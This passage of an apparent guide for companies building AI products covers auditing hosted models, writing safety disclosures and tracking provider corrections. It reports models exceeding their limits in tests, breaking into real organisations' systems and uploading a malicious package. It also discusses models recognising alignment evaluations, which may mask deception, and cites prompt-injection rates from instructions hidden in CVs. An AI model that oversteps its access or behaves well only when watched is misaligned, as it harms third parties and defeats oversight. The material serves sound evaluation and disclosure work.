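Most of the statistical tests need a copy of the model that the auditor controls. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the host's responses with the copy's. The auditor uses the copy to generate many responses to each prompt, scores them, and finds where the host's response ranks among them. If both models are the same, the host's response is equally likely to land at any rank. If its responses keep landing near the top or bottom, something differs between the host's model and the copy.

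The test checks for any departure from the reference model, whether the host compressed the model, fine-tuned it, added instructions or replaced it. Its prompts are meant to look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest host can't spot the audit and serve the reference model only while it runs.

Honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose how varied the output should be, and may penalise repetition or add a default prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that requires an exact match can therefore flag an honest host.

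*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these differences from real substitution. The auditor sends prompts to the host and has a local copy of the model measure how surprising each returned text is. In simplified form, the score is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that stand out. The method first adjusts the temperature setting so that the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses with a z-score above 3 and flags the host if it has more of them than an honest host would plausibly produce. The researchers set that limit by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each test condition.

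The researchers tried the method on 26 apparently honest services, each offering one of two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then mixed in responses from other models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Two older methods, including the rank-based one, caught none of the main substitutes in the conditions where the researchers compared the methods.

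The results for one of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, show where the method struggles.

| Substitute for 10% of 200 requests | Caught, short responses with fixed settings | Caught, ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
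| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect. The method still missed it after 400 requests through the developer's own platform at ordinary settings. This is a drawback for Hollin, whose most likely problem is a mix-up between Tarn 4.0 and Tarn 4.1.

The researchers created the substitutions themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real hosts cheat. They also judged the hosts to be honest based on published information and a short probe, without inspecting the servers. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting a model, the false-alarm rate would be slightly inaccurate.

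#### What Hollin can do without the weights

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Even a very small builder could afford that, but the method needs the model's weights. If Tarn's weights are not public, Hollin could instead send the same 200 CVs to the host and to the provider's own service, if the provider sells access directly, and compare the scores and summaries. Hollin could then ask the host about any clear difference. A close match would be some reassurance, though the provider's service may have added instructions of its own.

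Before using any of these methods, a builder has to decide what counts as a difference. *API-TAIL* deliberately ignores many added prompts and sampling settings because they don't show that a host is cheating. But those changes could still alter how often a model follows hidden instructions. A builder whose host passed could report that it found no sign of substitution in a test of 200 requests on a given date, but it couldn't claim on that basis that the provider's safety results apply to the hosted model.

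### Why a true result may not carry over

Hollin's customers use an assistant with several parts besides Tarn 4.1, and these could change a test result even if Tarn 4.1 is the right model and the provider's figures are correct. Neumann and Singh sort such parts by what they do to the data or the model. Some examples for a CV-screening product show how each kind could affect the result.

| What the part does | Example | Possible effect |
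|---|---|---|
| Adds information or abilities | A web search that looks up previous employers | Attackers can hide instructions on a web page |
| Changes how the model behaves | Hollin's prompt and scoring rules | The model may resist hidden instructions more or less often |
| Adds information about the user | A recruiter's saved preferences | The scores may reflect the recruiter's prejudices |
| Blocks or removes something | The filter for white text | Fewer attacks reach the model |
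| Changes how the answer looks | Conversion into a score out of 100 | The recruiter never sees the model's doubts |

These effects can combine in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose Hollin's filter removes white text from a CV, and the assistant then searches for one of the applicant's former employers. If the search returns a page with hidden instructions, those instructions reach the model after the filter has run. The filter would still have passed Hollin's test, so Hollin needs to test the whole assistant and repeat the test when it adds a tool.

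#### The 2026 voting-information test

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of seven AI products. The testers used the exact wording of popular Google searches as their questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

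NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If the results were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors.

Anthropic's reply still matters to product builders because they use the developer interface. In an April announcement, Anthropic described two features of Claude.ai, its own website: a system prompt on political neutrality and a banner that sends voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A builder shouldn't expect to get either with the model. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but a model can search only if someone has turned search on.

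Companies had given much the same explanation two years earlier. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a Meta spokesman objected that testers had queried a developer model that the public would not use. When Meta put the same prompts to its public chatbot, most responses directed users to official sources. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Anthropic had said it would add safeguards to its own chatbot first and hoped to improve the controls on its developer interface later.

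Anthropic's April claims could all be true of the models it tested and still reveal little about the errors in October. The 600 prompts measured whether Claude followed Anthropic's election policy, and the other test measured whether it searched. Neither measured whether it gave the right registration deadline. A company that advertised its voter-information chatbot as giving "100% appropriate responses" would be citing an accurate figure that does not measure whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

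The products also failed to answer 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This difference gives Hollin a reason not to assume that an English result holds in Munich.

A builder should list the safeguards that were on when the provider ran each test and check which of them its own product has. If the card doesn't specify them, Hollin can ask the provider. It can quote the provider's result as applying to the model with those safeguards, and use its own test to describe the assistant.

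### When the model suspects a test

Test results are useful because people expect the model to behave similarly in ordinary use, which is harder to assume if the model can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

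This doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. It does limit what a clean result can prove. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 alignment tests without a failure, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. By the 3/n rule, the 1,000 tests support a failure rate below 0.3% under test conditions. But only 40 of them show what the model does when it doesn't suspect anything, and

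3/40 = 7.5%

A provider that reported "below 0.3%" as the rate for everyday use would be assuming that suspicion made no difference. Even the 7.5% figure assumes that the 40 cases were typical, but the model may have missed the signs because those scenarios were unusual.

The problem is most serious for tests of deception or evasion of oversight, where a model might pass because it behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. It matters less for ordinary mistakes, because a model that misreads a two-column CV will probably misread it during a test too.

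Hollin has an advantage over the provider here because its real work consists of CVs and job descriptions, so its tests can look exactly like ordinary use. It can give test CVs realistic names and work histories, mix them with normal traffic in a trial account and avoid words such as "test" in the prompt. These tests won't show how the model behaves as an autonomous agent, but Hollin doesn't use it as one.

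When Hollin repeats a provider's alignment result, it should include what the provider disclosed about whether the model suspected it was being tested. If the provider disclosed nothing, Hollin can ask how often the model suspected a test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

### What an evaluator with more access can find

Outside evaluators can check some claims that Hollin can't. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study illustrates what an outside check can and can't establish, although it has nothing to do with recruitment.

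According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment from Anthropic, but received free use of the company's models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, data on computing power and performance results for released and unreleased models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

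METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Readers can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say which findings depended on it.

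This arrangement is much better than silent redaction. A reader who knows that important evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight, or decide to trust METR's judgement. Evaluators without the right to disclose redactions might have to publish a report that looks complete when it isn't. A product builder that relies on an outside evaluation should find out whether the provider could edit it and whether the evaluator could disclose the edits.

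#### A true statement that told readers too little

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it judged that the report understated the acceleration and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

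*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report differ. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

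The public wording was arithmetically defensible, since 1.97 is below two, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A product builder would have seen only the public version, so it couldn't have discovered either fact.

A builder that repeated Anthropic's statement in September would have had no particular reason to doubt it. After METR's review came out on 5 November, the builder could still report that Anthropic and METR both considered the catastrophic risk low. It should then add that METR disagreed with how Anthropic had described the pace of research, because quoting only the agreement would mislead readers about the review.

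### What the AI Office can demand

METR worked at Anthropic on terms the company had accepted, but the European Commission can compel access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.

The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026*, in force since 10 August. When the European Commission requests access, its decision specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can request access to the programming interface, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

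The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This stops the provider from collecting the test prompts and training the next version to pass them, though the model could still recognise a test.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work on its behalf. To assess their independence, it considers any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with the provider, and any contract they had with it in the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons, and the Commission can cancel an appointment if the expert loses independence or fails to protect confidential information.

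These powers would let the Commission check almost anything in the last three rows of the table of claims, including what a model can do without its safeguards. But Hollin can't order an evaluation and has no right to see the evidence. The regulation gives the provider under investigation access to the case file, with protection for trade secrets. If a product builder's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must let that builder comment before it decides to close them without a fine, but this right doesn't include access to the test results.

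Hollin also can't treat the AI Office's power to evaluate Tarn as evidence that the model is safe, because the Office can evaluate every general-purpose model on the EU market. If the Commission publishes a finding about Tarn, Hollin can cite it, along with its date and the version it covers. Otherwise, Hollin shouldn't suggest that the model has passed an evaluation.

### Grading outside audits

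Governments could also require regular audits by independent firms. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their models and independent evaluators with legal protection check safety claims. They noted that policymakers in Illinois and New York were then considering bills with annual third-party audits.

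A builder learns very little from the word "audited" alone. The auditor may have read the system card and tried the public model, or may have spent months inside the company. Grading audits by how much access the auditor had would show the difference, and the levels below are one way to do it.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What a builder could then say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published documents and the model on sale | An outside firm repeated the public tests and found similar results |
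| 2 | The provider's unpublished results, prompts and scoring rules | An outside firm checked that the published figures match the provider's records |
| 3 | Versions without safeguards, training records and staff interviews | An outside firm tested claims that customers can't check |
| 4 | The same material, with staff-level access and repeat visits after major updates | An outside firm also checked whether the findings still held for later versions |

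Hollin would benefit most from level 2. An auditor could confirm that the provider recorded 27 failures in 500 German documents, and that it hadn't run the test several times and published the best result. Hollin and the provider could arrange a very small audit of this kind by agreeing to have a trusted third party confirm that one figure. METR's work at Anthropic had features of levels 2 and 3, but it covered one subject and ended after 11 weeks.

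One thorough audit of a provider could serve thousands of companies downstream, as with smelters. Grading audits by depth would also give a provider credit for opening its records. At present, a shallow audit and a deep one can look alike in a sales brochure.

Customers may mistake the level for a safety rating, but an auditor can carry out a level 4 audit and conclude that the model is dangerous. Deep audits are also expensive, which could favour the largest providers. An audit firm that depends on a provider for most of its income may hesitate to publish bad news. A public list of auditors with rules like the Commission's on contracts in the previous 12 months would help, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if providers still chose their own auditors.

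Audits also go out of date. If the provider replaces Tarn 4.1 in March, a level 3 audit from January covers a model that Hollin no longer uses. Before citing an audit, Hollin should obtain the auditor's name, the version and dates covered, the access the auditor had, the conclusion in the auditor's own words and a statement of whether the provider removed anything. If the provider supplies only a certificate, Hollin can report that the certificate exists but has no basis for describing what the auditor found.

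## Writing the disclosure and keeping it correct

Hollin now has an inventory of published documents, replies to some of its questions and results from its own tests. The employer in Munich and Denver needs these in a form it can use. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also requires a developer's information to be reasonably understandable to the employers that receive it. The employer should be able to see who checked each statement and which version it covers.

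### Drafting in seven steps

1. Write the product version, the model version and the date at the top.
2. List the questions this reader needs answered. An employer mostly needs to know about wrong scores, unequal treatment and manipulation by applicants.
3. Answer each question with a count, such as "9 of 600 summaries". A percentage alone doesn't show how large the test was.
4. Label the answer by its support.
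5. Add the source, the date and the model version, and say whether the test covered the whole product or only the model.
6. Give each gap its own row, as prominent as any result.
7. Ask a colleague who didn't write the disclosure to trace every row to a saved document.

In step 2, Hollin includes every relevant weakness it knows about, whoever found it. It can leave out favourable claims.

### The support labels

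| Label | When to use it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by us | The builder ran the test and kept the results | Number of trials, product version, date |
| Stated by the provider, confirmed by an outsider | Someone independent checked this claim for this version | Who checked, what they examined and who paid |
| Stated by the provider, unchecked | The provider's word is the only evidence | The document or letter, model version, date |
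| Requested and refused | The provider declined to answer | Dates of the request and refusal, reason given |
| Not requested | The builder never asked | Why it didn't ask |

The labels show who checked a claim, not how strong the evidence is. If Hollin ran a test on 20 CVs, it could label the result "tested by us", but the result would be weaker evidence than a provider's careful test on 2,000 documents. The number of trials therefore has to appear beside the label.

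If a supplier hasn't answered, Hollin writes "requested, no answer", because calling silence a refusal would be unfair. If the supplier replies that it never ran a test, Hollin labels that reply unchecked, because it is the supplier's own statement.

Firms will be tempted to leave out "not requested" because it shows they made no effort. Rule 409 guards against this by requiring a company to report the result of its request.

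### Why "unknown" must look different from "none"

Software security has a well-developed practice for marking gaps. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including the components inside other components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to find which of its programs use it. If a list omits the component because the list's author didn't know about it, the company may wrongly conclude that the program is safe.

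*The Minimum Elements*, published in 2021 by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, required anyone listing a program's components to mark "known unknowns". They had to distinguish a component that contains no others from one whose contents they didn't know. Readers were to assume that a list was incomplete unless its author said otherwise.

This left it unclear whether an author didn't know a fact or had chosen not to share it. The US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and its partners addressed this in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Under that document, an author who leaves out required information should state whether it is unknown or withheld, and should give recipients a way to ask about any security information the author has removed. Recipients may treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential facts.

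SPDX, a common file format for these lists, has separate values for the two ideas. According to SPDX's *Individual* entry for "none", an author should use that value only with sufficient evidence that nothing exists. The value "noassertion" means that the author makes no claim either way. OMG's draft *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* lets authors use "noassertion" for a software licence when they tried and failed to identify the licence, never tried, or chose to provide nothing.

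Hollin faces the same choice when it describes what the host does to the model. It can truthfully write "Added instructions: unknown; we asked on 7 December and have had no answer". Writing "Added instructions: none" would make a claim about the host's servers that Hollin has no evidence for.

#### Lists for AI systems

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what such a list should contain for an AI system. Under the guidance, the list's author should enter "unknown" for the version number if the model's producer doesn't give one. The author should also enter "unknown" for the model's hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from its files, if they can't access those files. Hollin would enter "Tarn 4.1" for the version, but "unknown" for the hash because it rents the model and has no access to the files.

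Under the guidance, a model's description should include known weaknesses and limitations, and the author can link to the system card. A field for security metrics could hold the success rate of attacks that use hidden instructions. But there is no dedicated field for bias tests or invented facts, and the guidance doesn't explain how to mark a test result that the provider refused to share. CISA's later document adds no fields for AI, but it applies to AI software too, so authors can use its distinction between unknown and withheld information. A builder that supplies such a list will still need a separate disclosure for most safety tests.

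### Hollin's disclosure

The provider allowed Hollin to quote its figures on condition that Hollin names it, so the invented companies now need names. Fellside trained Tarn, Garth Cloud is the host, and Pell is a testing firm that Fellside paid to check one figure. Hollin sends this to employers:

> Hollin Assistant 3.2: test results and gaps, 15 January 2027
>
> The assistant runs on Fellside's model Tarn 4.1, which we rent through Garth Cloud and have not retrained. Fellside refused to share its results on unequal treatment, and Garth Cloud hasn't told us whether it alters the model. Use the assistant only for CVs in English and German. Before you rely on a qualification in a summary, check that it appears in the CV.

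| Question | Result | Support | Source and date | Product or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant follow instructions hidden in English CVs? | In 3 of 1,000 attempts (0.3%) | Tested by us | Hollin, 11 January 2027 | Product |
| Does it follow them in German CVs? | In 14 of 1,000 attempts (1.4%) | Tested by us | Hollin, 12 January 2027 | Product |
| Does the model follow instructions hidden in English documents? | In 31 of 2,000 (1.6%), with Fellside's default prompt and no added filters | Stated by the provider, unchecked | Fellside's letter of 18 December 2026 about its August test | Tarn 4.1 only |
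| Does the model follow them in German documents? | In 27 of 500 (5.4%), under the same conditions | Stated by the provider, confirmed by an outsider | Same letter; Pell, paid by Fellside, compared the count with Fellside's records on 8 January 2027 but did not repeat the test | Tarn 4.1 only |
| Do summaries contain invented qualifications? | 9 of 600 did (1.5%), 8 of them from two-column CVs | Tested by us | Hollin, 5 January 2027 | Product |
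| Do scores differ between men's and women's names? | Average gap of 0.3 points out of 100 in 400 matched pairs of English CVs; 12 pairs (3%) differed by more than 5 points | Tested by us | Hollin, 6 January 2027 | Product |
| Does the model treat people differently by sex, age, ethnic origin or disability? | Unknown to us | Requested and refused | We asked on 7 December; on 18 December Fellside replied that it has results but keeps them confidential | Tarn 4.1 only |
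| Does the host compress the model, add instructions or filter answers? | Unknown to us | Requested, no answer | We asked Garth Cloud on 7 December and 4 January | Model as hosted |
| Does the assistant resist hidden instructions in other languages? | Unknown to us | Not requested | We neither tested this nor asked, because we don't support other languages | Neither |

Hollin left out two favourable figures. One is Tarn's published bias score, which is for Tarn 4.0 and doesn't involve CVs. The other is Fellside's finding that the model invents facts in only 0.5% of summaries, but Hollin has a less favourable result from actual CVs.

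Hollin kept Fellside's figures on hidden instructions, although its own are lower, because they show employers what might happen if Hollin's filter failed. Hollin doesn't claim that its filter cut the German rate from 5.4% to 1.4%, because the two tests used different documents, prompts and attacks. To measure the filter's effect, Hollin would have to run the same attacks with the filter on and off.

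#### The version for an applicant

An applicant has little use for nine rows. Hollin gives employers three sentences to put in their notices:

> This employer uses Hollin Assistant to give your CV a score out of 100, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. In our tests, between one and two in every 100 summaries mentioned a qualification that wasn't in the CV. Average scores for men's and women's names differed by less than one point, but we haven't tested whether age, ethnic origin or disability affects scores.

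The second sentence describes an error that an applicant can act on, because Senate Bill 26-189 lets a rejected applicant ask the employer to correct wrong personal data, but not the score itself. The Act also requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English, so the employer may need translations and a version that works with a screen reader.

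### Better wording

Sales language often ends up in disclosures because someone copied it from a website. A row from the table can replace most of it.

| Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "Rigorously safety-tested" | "Fellside reports that in August 2026 Tarn 4.1 followed hidden instructions in 31 of 2,000 English documents. We have not checked this figure." |
| "Independently verified" | "Pell compared Fellside's German figure with Fellside's records. It did not repeat the test." |
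| "Protected against manipulation" | "The assistant followed hidden instructions in 14 of 1,000 German CVs in our January test." |
| "No known bias" | "We compared men's and women's names in 400 pairs of CVs. We haven't tested for age, ethnic origin or disability." |
| "Data not available" | "Fellside has results on unequal treatment and refused to share them on 18 December 2026." |

The better versions are longer, but they are specific enough for a reader to dispute. Nobody can disprove the claim that a product was "rigorously" tested, because the word has no defined standard.

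### Do readers notice the qualifications?

The best evidence comes from food labels. *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers* (Derby and Levy, 2005) reports a study in which 1,920 shoppers in five American malls saw labels that linked a food to a lower risk of disease. Some labels qualified the claim in words, from "promising but not conclusive" down to "very limited and preliminary". Others gave the evidence a grade of B, C or D. The shoppers then rated on a seven-point scale how certain the science was.

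Shoppers rated the evidence about the same whichever worded qualification they saw. The grades did convey which evidence was stronger, but for tuna and eggs, a claim with the B or C grade it deserved seemed more certain to shoppers than the same claim with no grade.

More information didn't solve the problem either. Some shoppers first read a one-page summary of the evidence. Even when the summary pointed out major weaknesses, they judged the evidence no weaker than did shoppers who had seen only an unqualified claim.

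A later experiment by the US Food and Drug Administration, *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, had somewhat better results. Labels for weak evidence (levels C and D) lowered people's ratings. But people often failed to distinguish the best evidence from the second-best, and adding an "A" to the best claims didn't reliably help.

There is little direct evidence on AI disclosures. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 participants how much a disclaimer influenced them and found that its position had no significant effect on their answers. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people read news with different AI disclosures. Those who saw detailed disclosures trusted the news less than those who saw a single line. Lower trust is the right response if the details reveal that nobody has checked a claim, so this result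 alone is not a reason for a firm to say less.

These results come from shoppers glancing at a carton, so they may not carry over to Hollin's customers, who are procurement staff comparing vendors. They still give Hollin reason to prefer counts to adjectives and to avoid letter grades. They also suggest that employers may overlook the difference between "confirmed by an outsider" and "unchecked". Hollin's safest course is to put the most important gaps in the opening paragraph, along with what the employer should do about them. An employer that forgets the labels can still follow the instruction to use the assistant only for English and German CVs.

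Hollin could test its draft by asking five recruiters which figures Hollin had checked itself and whether they could use the assistant for a French CV. Five people are too few to measure how often readers misunderstand the draft, but if two of them give the same wrong answer, Hollin should rewrite that part.

### Reviewing someone else's disclosure

Suppose a competitor of Hollin's, whose product also runs on Tarn 4.1, publishes this:

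> Our screening tool runs on Tarn, whose rigorous safety testing guarantees reliable results. Tarn resists 99% of hidden instructions. We know of no bias problems. Annex D describes limitations.

It contains four common failures, and a reviewer can find each with a simple check.

In the first sentence, the competitor endorses a claim it hasn't checked. The word "guarantees" turns Fellside's testing into the competitor's own promise. The reviewer should check who ran each test mentioned in the text, and can start with verbs such as "ensures", "proves" and "confirms". If a sentence doesn't say who ran a test, the competitor should be able to produce its own records of it.

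The competitor took the 99% figure from the June system card, which covers a different version, Tarn 4.0. The missing version number is a sign of this mismatch. The reviewer should compare the model identifier in the product's request logs with the version named in the source. A test date well before the model's release is another warning sign, since the provider may have changed the model in between.

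The competitor could truthfully write "We know of no bias problems" whether it had tested 10,000 CVs and found no problems or had tested none, so readers may mistake a lack of testing for a clean result. The reviewer should ask which test would have revealed a problem. If there was no such test and the competitor never asked Fellside for one, the accurate label is "not requested".

The last sentence obscures a gap. Fellside refused to share its results on unequal treatment, which is mentioned on the third page of Annex D but should be stated beside the sentence about bias. A reviewer can find such problems by listing the gaps in the builder's inventory and checking how far each one appears from the claim it limits. If the builder won't show its inventory, the reviewer can at least search the annexes for "not", "unable" and "except".

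### Material updates and records in Colorado

Colorado law is unusually specific about which changes a builder must report. It defines a material update as an update, patch, release, revision or new version, including changes to associated software, model parameters, default settings or documentation. A change counts only if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect either the product's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use, or the intended use that the developer has stated. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect.

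Replacing Tarn 4.1 with a new version would probably be a material update for Hollin, but changing the colour of the score would not. If Hollin repairs its white-text filter and some scores change noticeably, it should notify employers, even if its engineers call the repair a bug fix.

The duty to notify covers material updates and changes to a product's limitations or risk mitigation. A new finding about an unchanged model can therefore require a notice if it reveals a limitation that Hollin hadn't reported. Hollin can publish the details in release notes, but it must tell each employer directly that it has done so.

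Hollin must keep version identifiers, change logs, documentation and its notices for at least three years after creating each record. The employer's three years run from the date of each hiring decision, so they can end later than Hollin's. If Hollin writes the documentation for version 3.2 on 15 January 2027, it may discard it on 15 January 2030. An employer that uses version 3.2 to reject someone on 1 December 2027 must keep its own records until 1 December 2030. For more than ten months, the employer could have to defend that decision when Hollin had already discarded the documentation.

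Hollin should therefore keep each version's records for three years after the last employer stops using it. The AI Act will require Hollin to keep its technical file for ten years, so a single ten-year archive may be simpler.

### Changes that nobody announces, and models that disappear

A host can alter a model without telling Hollin, and "reasonably should know" gives Hollin a reason to look for such changes. One cheap method is to score the same 50 CVs every Monday and compare the average with that of earlier weeks. Suppose repeated scores for one CV normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Hollin could investigate whenever the average moves by more than

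3 × 2/√50 ≈ 0.85 points

If the variations are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, chance alone would set off this alarm about once in seven years. The average can stay the same when some scores rise and others fall, so Hollin should also look for individual CVs whose scores have changed sharply. Adding a few CVs with hidden instructions would help it notice a change in how well the model resists such instructions.

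Retirement is easier to spot, because the old model stops working. Before that happens, Hollin should run the old and new models on the same CVs and save the raw outputs. Once Tarn 4.1 is gone, Hollin can't repeat its tests, and the saved outputs will be the only evidence for what it told employers. It should also keep the old disclosure available, marked with the dates it applied, because an applicant may question a decision made months earlier.

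When Hollin switches from Tarn 4.1 to 4.2, it should keep the old version number in each row of the table until it has new results, and state that nobody has repeated the test on 4.2. Fellside's figures describe Tarn 4.1, and Hollin's own describe an assistant that ran on it.

### When the provider revises its own account

A provider can also learn something new about a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic's disclosures from July to September 2026 show how quickly a builder's description can go out of date.

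On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions online.

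In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of its own incidents and corrected its July account. It added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic wrote that this behaviour was more serious than anything in its earlier system cards and that it had no warning of it from its pre-release audits.

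A builder whose product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved, would have needed three different statements within a few months.

| Date of disclosure | Accurate statement |
|---|---|
| 1 June | "We have seen no report of Opus 4.7 attacking outside systems. We have not asked Anthropic." |
| 10 August | "Anthropic reported on 30 July that Opus 4.7 attacked a real organisation's system during a test. It believes the model took its target for part of a simulation." |
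| 1 October | "Anthropic now reports that Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed, without checking, that the attack was part of its task. The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models." |

The June statement remains true as a record of what the builder knew. The claim "Opus 4.7 has never attacked an outside system" might have been false when the builder wrote it. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for about seven months. Even a sincere assurance from the provider would have been wrong during that time.

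The space a disclosure gives to the incidents should depend on the product. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The disclosure for a CV-screening tool with no internet access may not need to mention the incidents, but the disclosure for a coding agent that can reach outside systems should. Any builder that quotes results from Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits should add that the audits missed this problem.

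Upgrading to a newer model doesn't remove the need for a warning. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour.

Builders also need to watch for findings published outside the system card. Anthropic plans to publish regular findings about its models' behaviour between cards, and it has agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR. Outsiders can also prompt corrections, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the pace of the company's research.

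### Triggers and deadlines

Colorado requires notice "within a reasonable time" but doesn't specify a number of days. Hollin has set its own targets, and a larger firm might set tighter ones.

| Trigger | What Hollin does | Hollin's target |
|---|---|---|
| Fellside or Garth Cloud announces a new version | Tests it, updates the table and notifies employers | Before switching, if the host allows it |
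| Fellside announces that it will retire Tarn 4.1 | Compares the old and new models and saves the outputs | 30 days before retirement |
| The Monday check shows an unexplained change | Asks the host, repeats the main tests and warns employers if the change is real | Starts within 1 working day; warns within 5 |
| Fellside or an outside evaluator reports a new weakness | Checks whether it affects the assistant and corrects the disclosure | 5 working days |
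| Hollin changes its prompt, scoring rules or filter | Repeats the affected tests | Before release |
| A supplier answers an old question | Replaces the "refused" or "no answer" row | 10 working days |
| An employer reports a serious error | Investigates and warns other employers if they could be affected | Starts within 1 working day |
| A relevant law or rule changes | Checks the contents against the new text | Before it takes effect |
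| Nothing has happened for three months | Checks suppliers' websites and repeats unanswered requests | Every quarter |

Contracts can set shorter limits, as the General Services Administration's clause does for federal suppliers.

A correction should show the old figure beside the new one, so that employers can tell whether they relied on it. Suppose Fellside discovers in March that it had counted some successful attacks as failures because the model followed only part of the hidden instruction. Hollin writes to every employer:

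> Correction, 9 March 2027
>
> On 15 January we told you that Tarn 4.1 followed hidden instructions in 27 of 500 German documents (5.4%). Fellside has corrected this to 36 of 500 (7.2%), because it had left out cases in which the model followed part of an instruction. We found the same mistake in our own test of German CVs. Our corrected result is 17 of 1,000 (1.7%), up from 14. Please compare the score with the CV before you invite or reject a German-speaking applicant.

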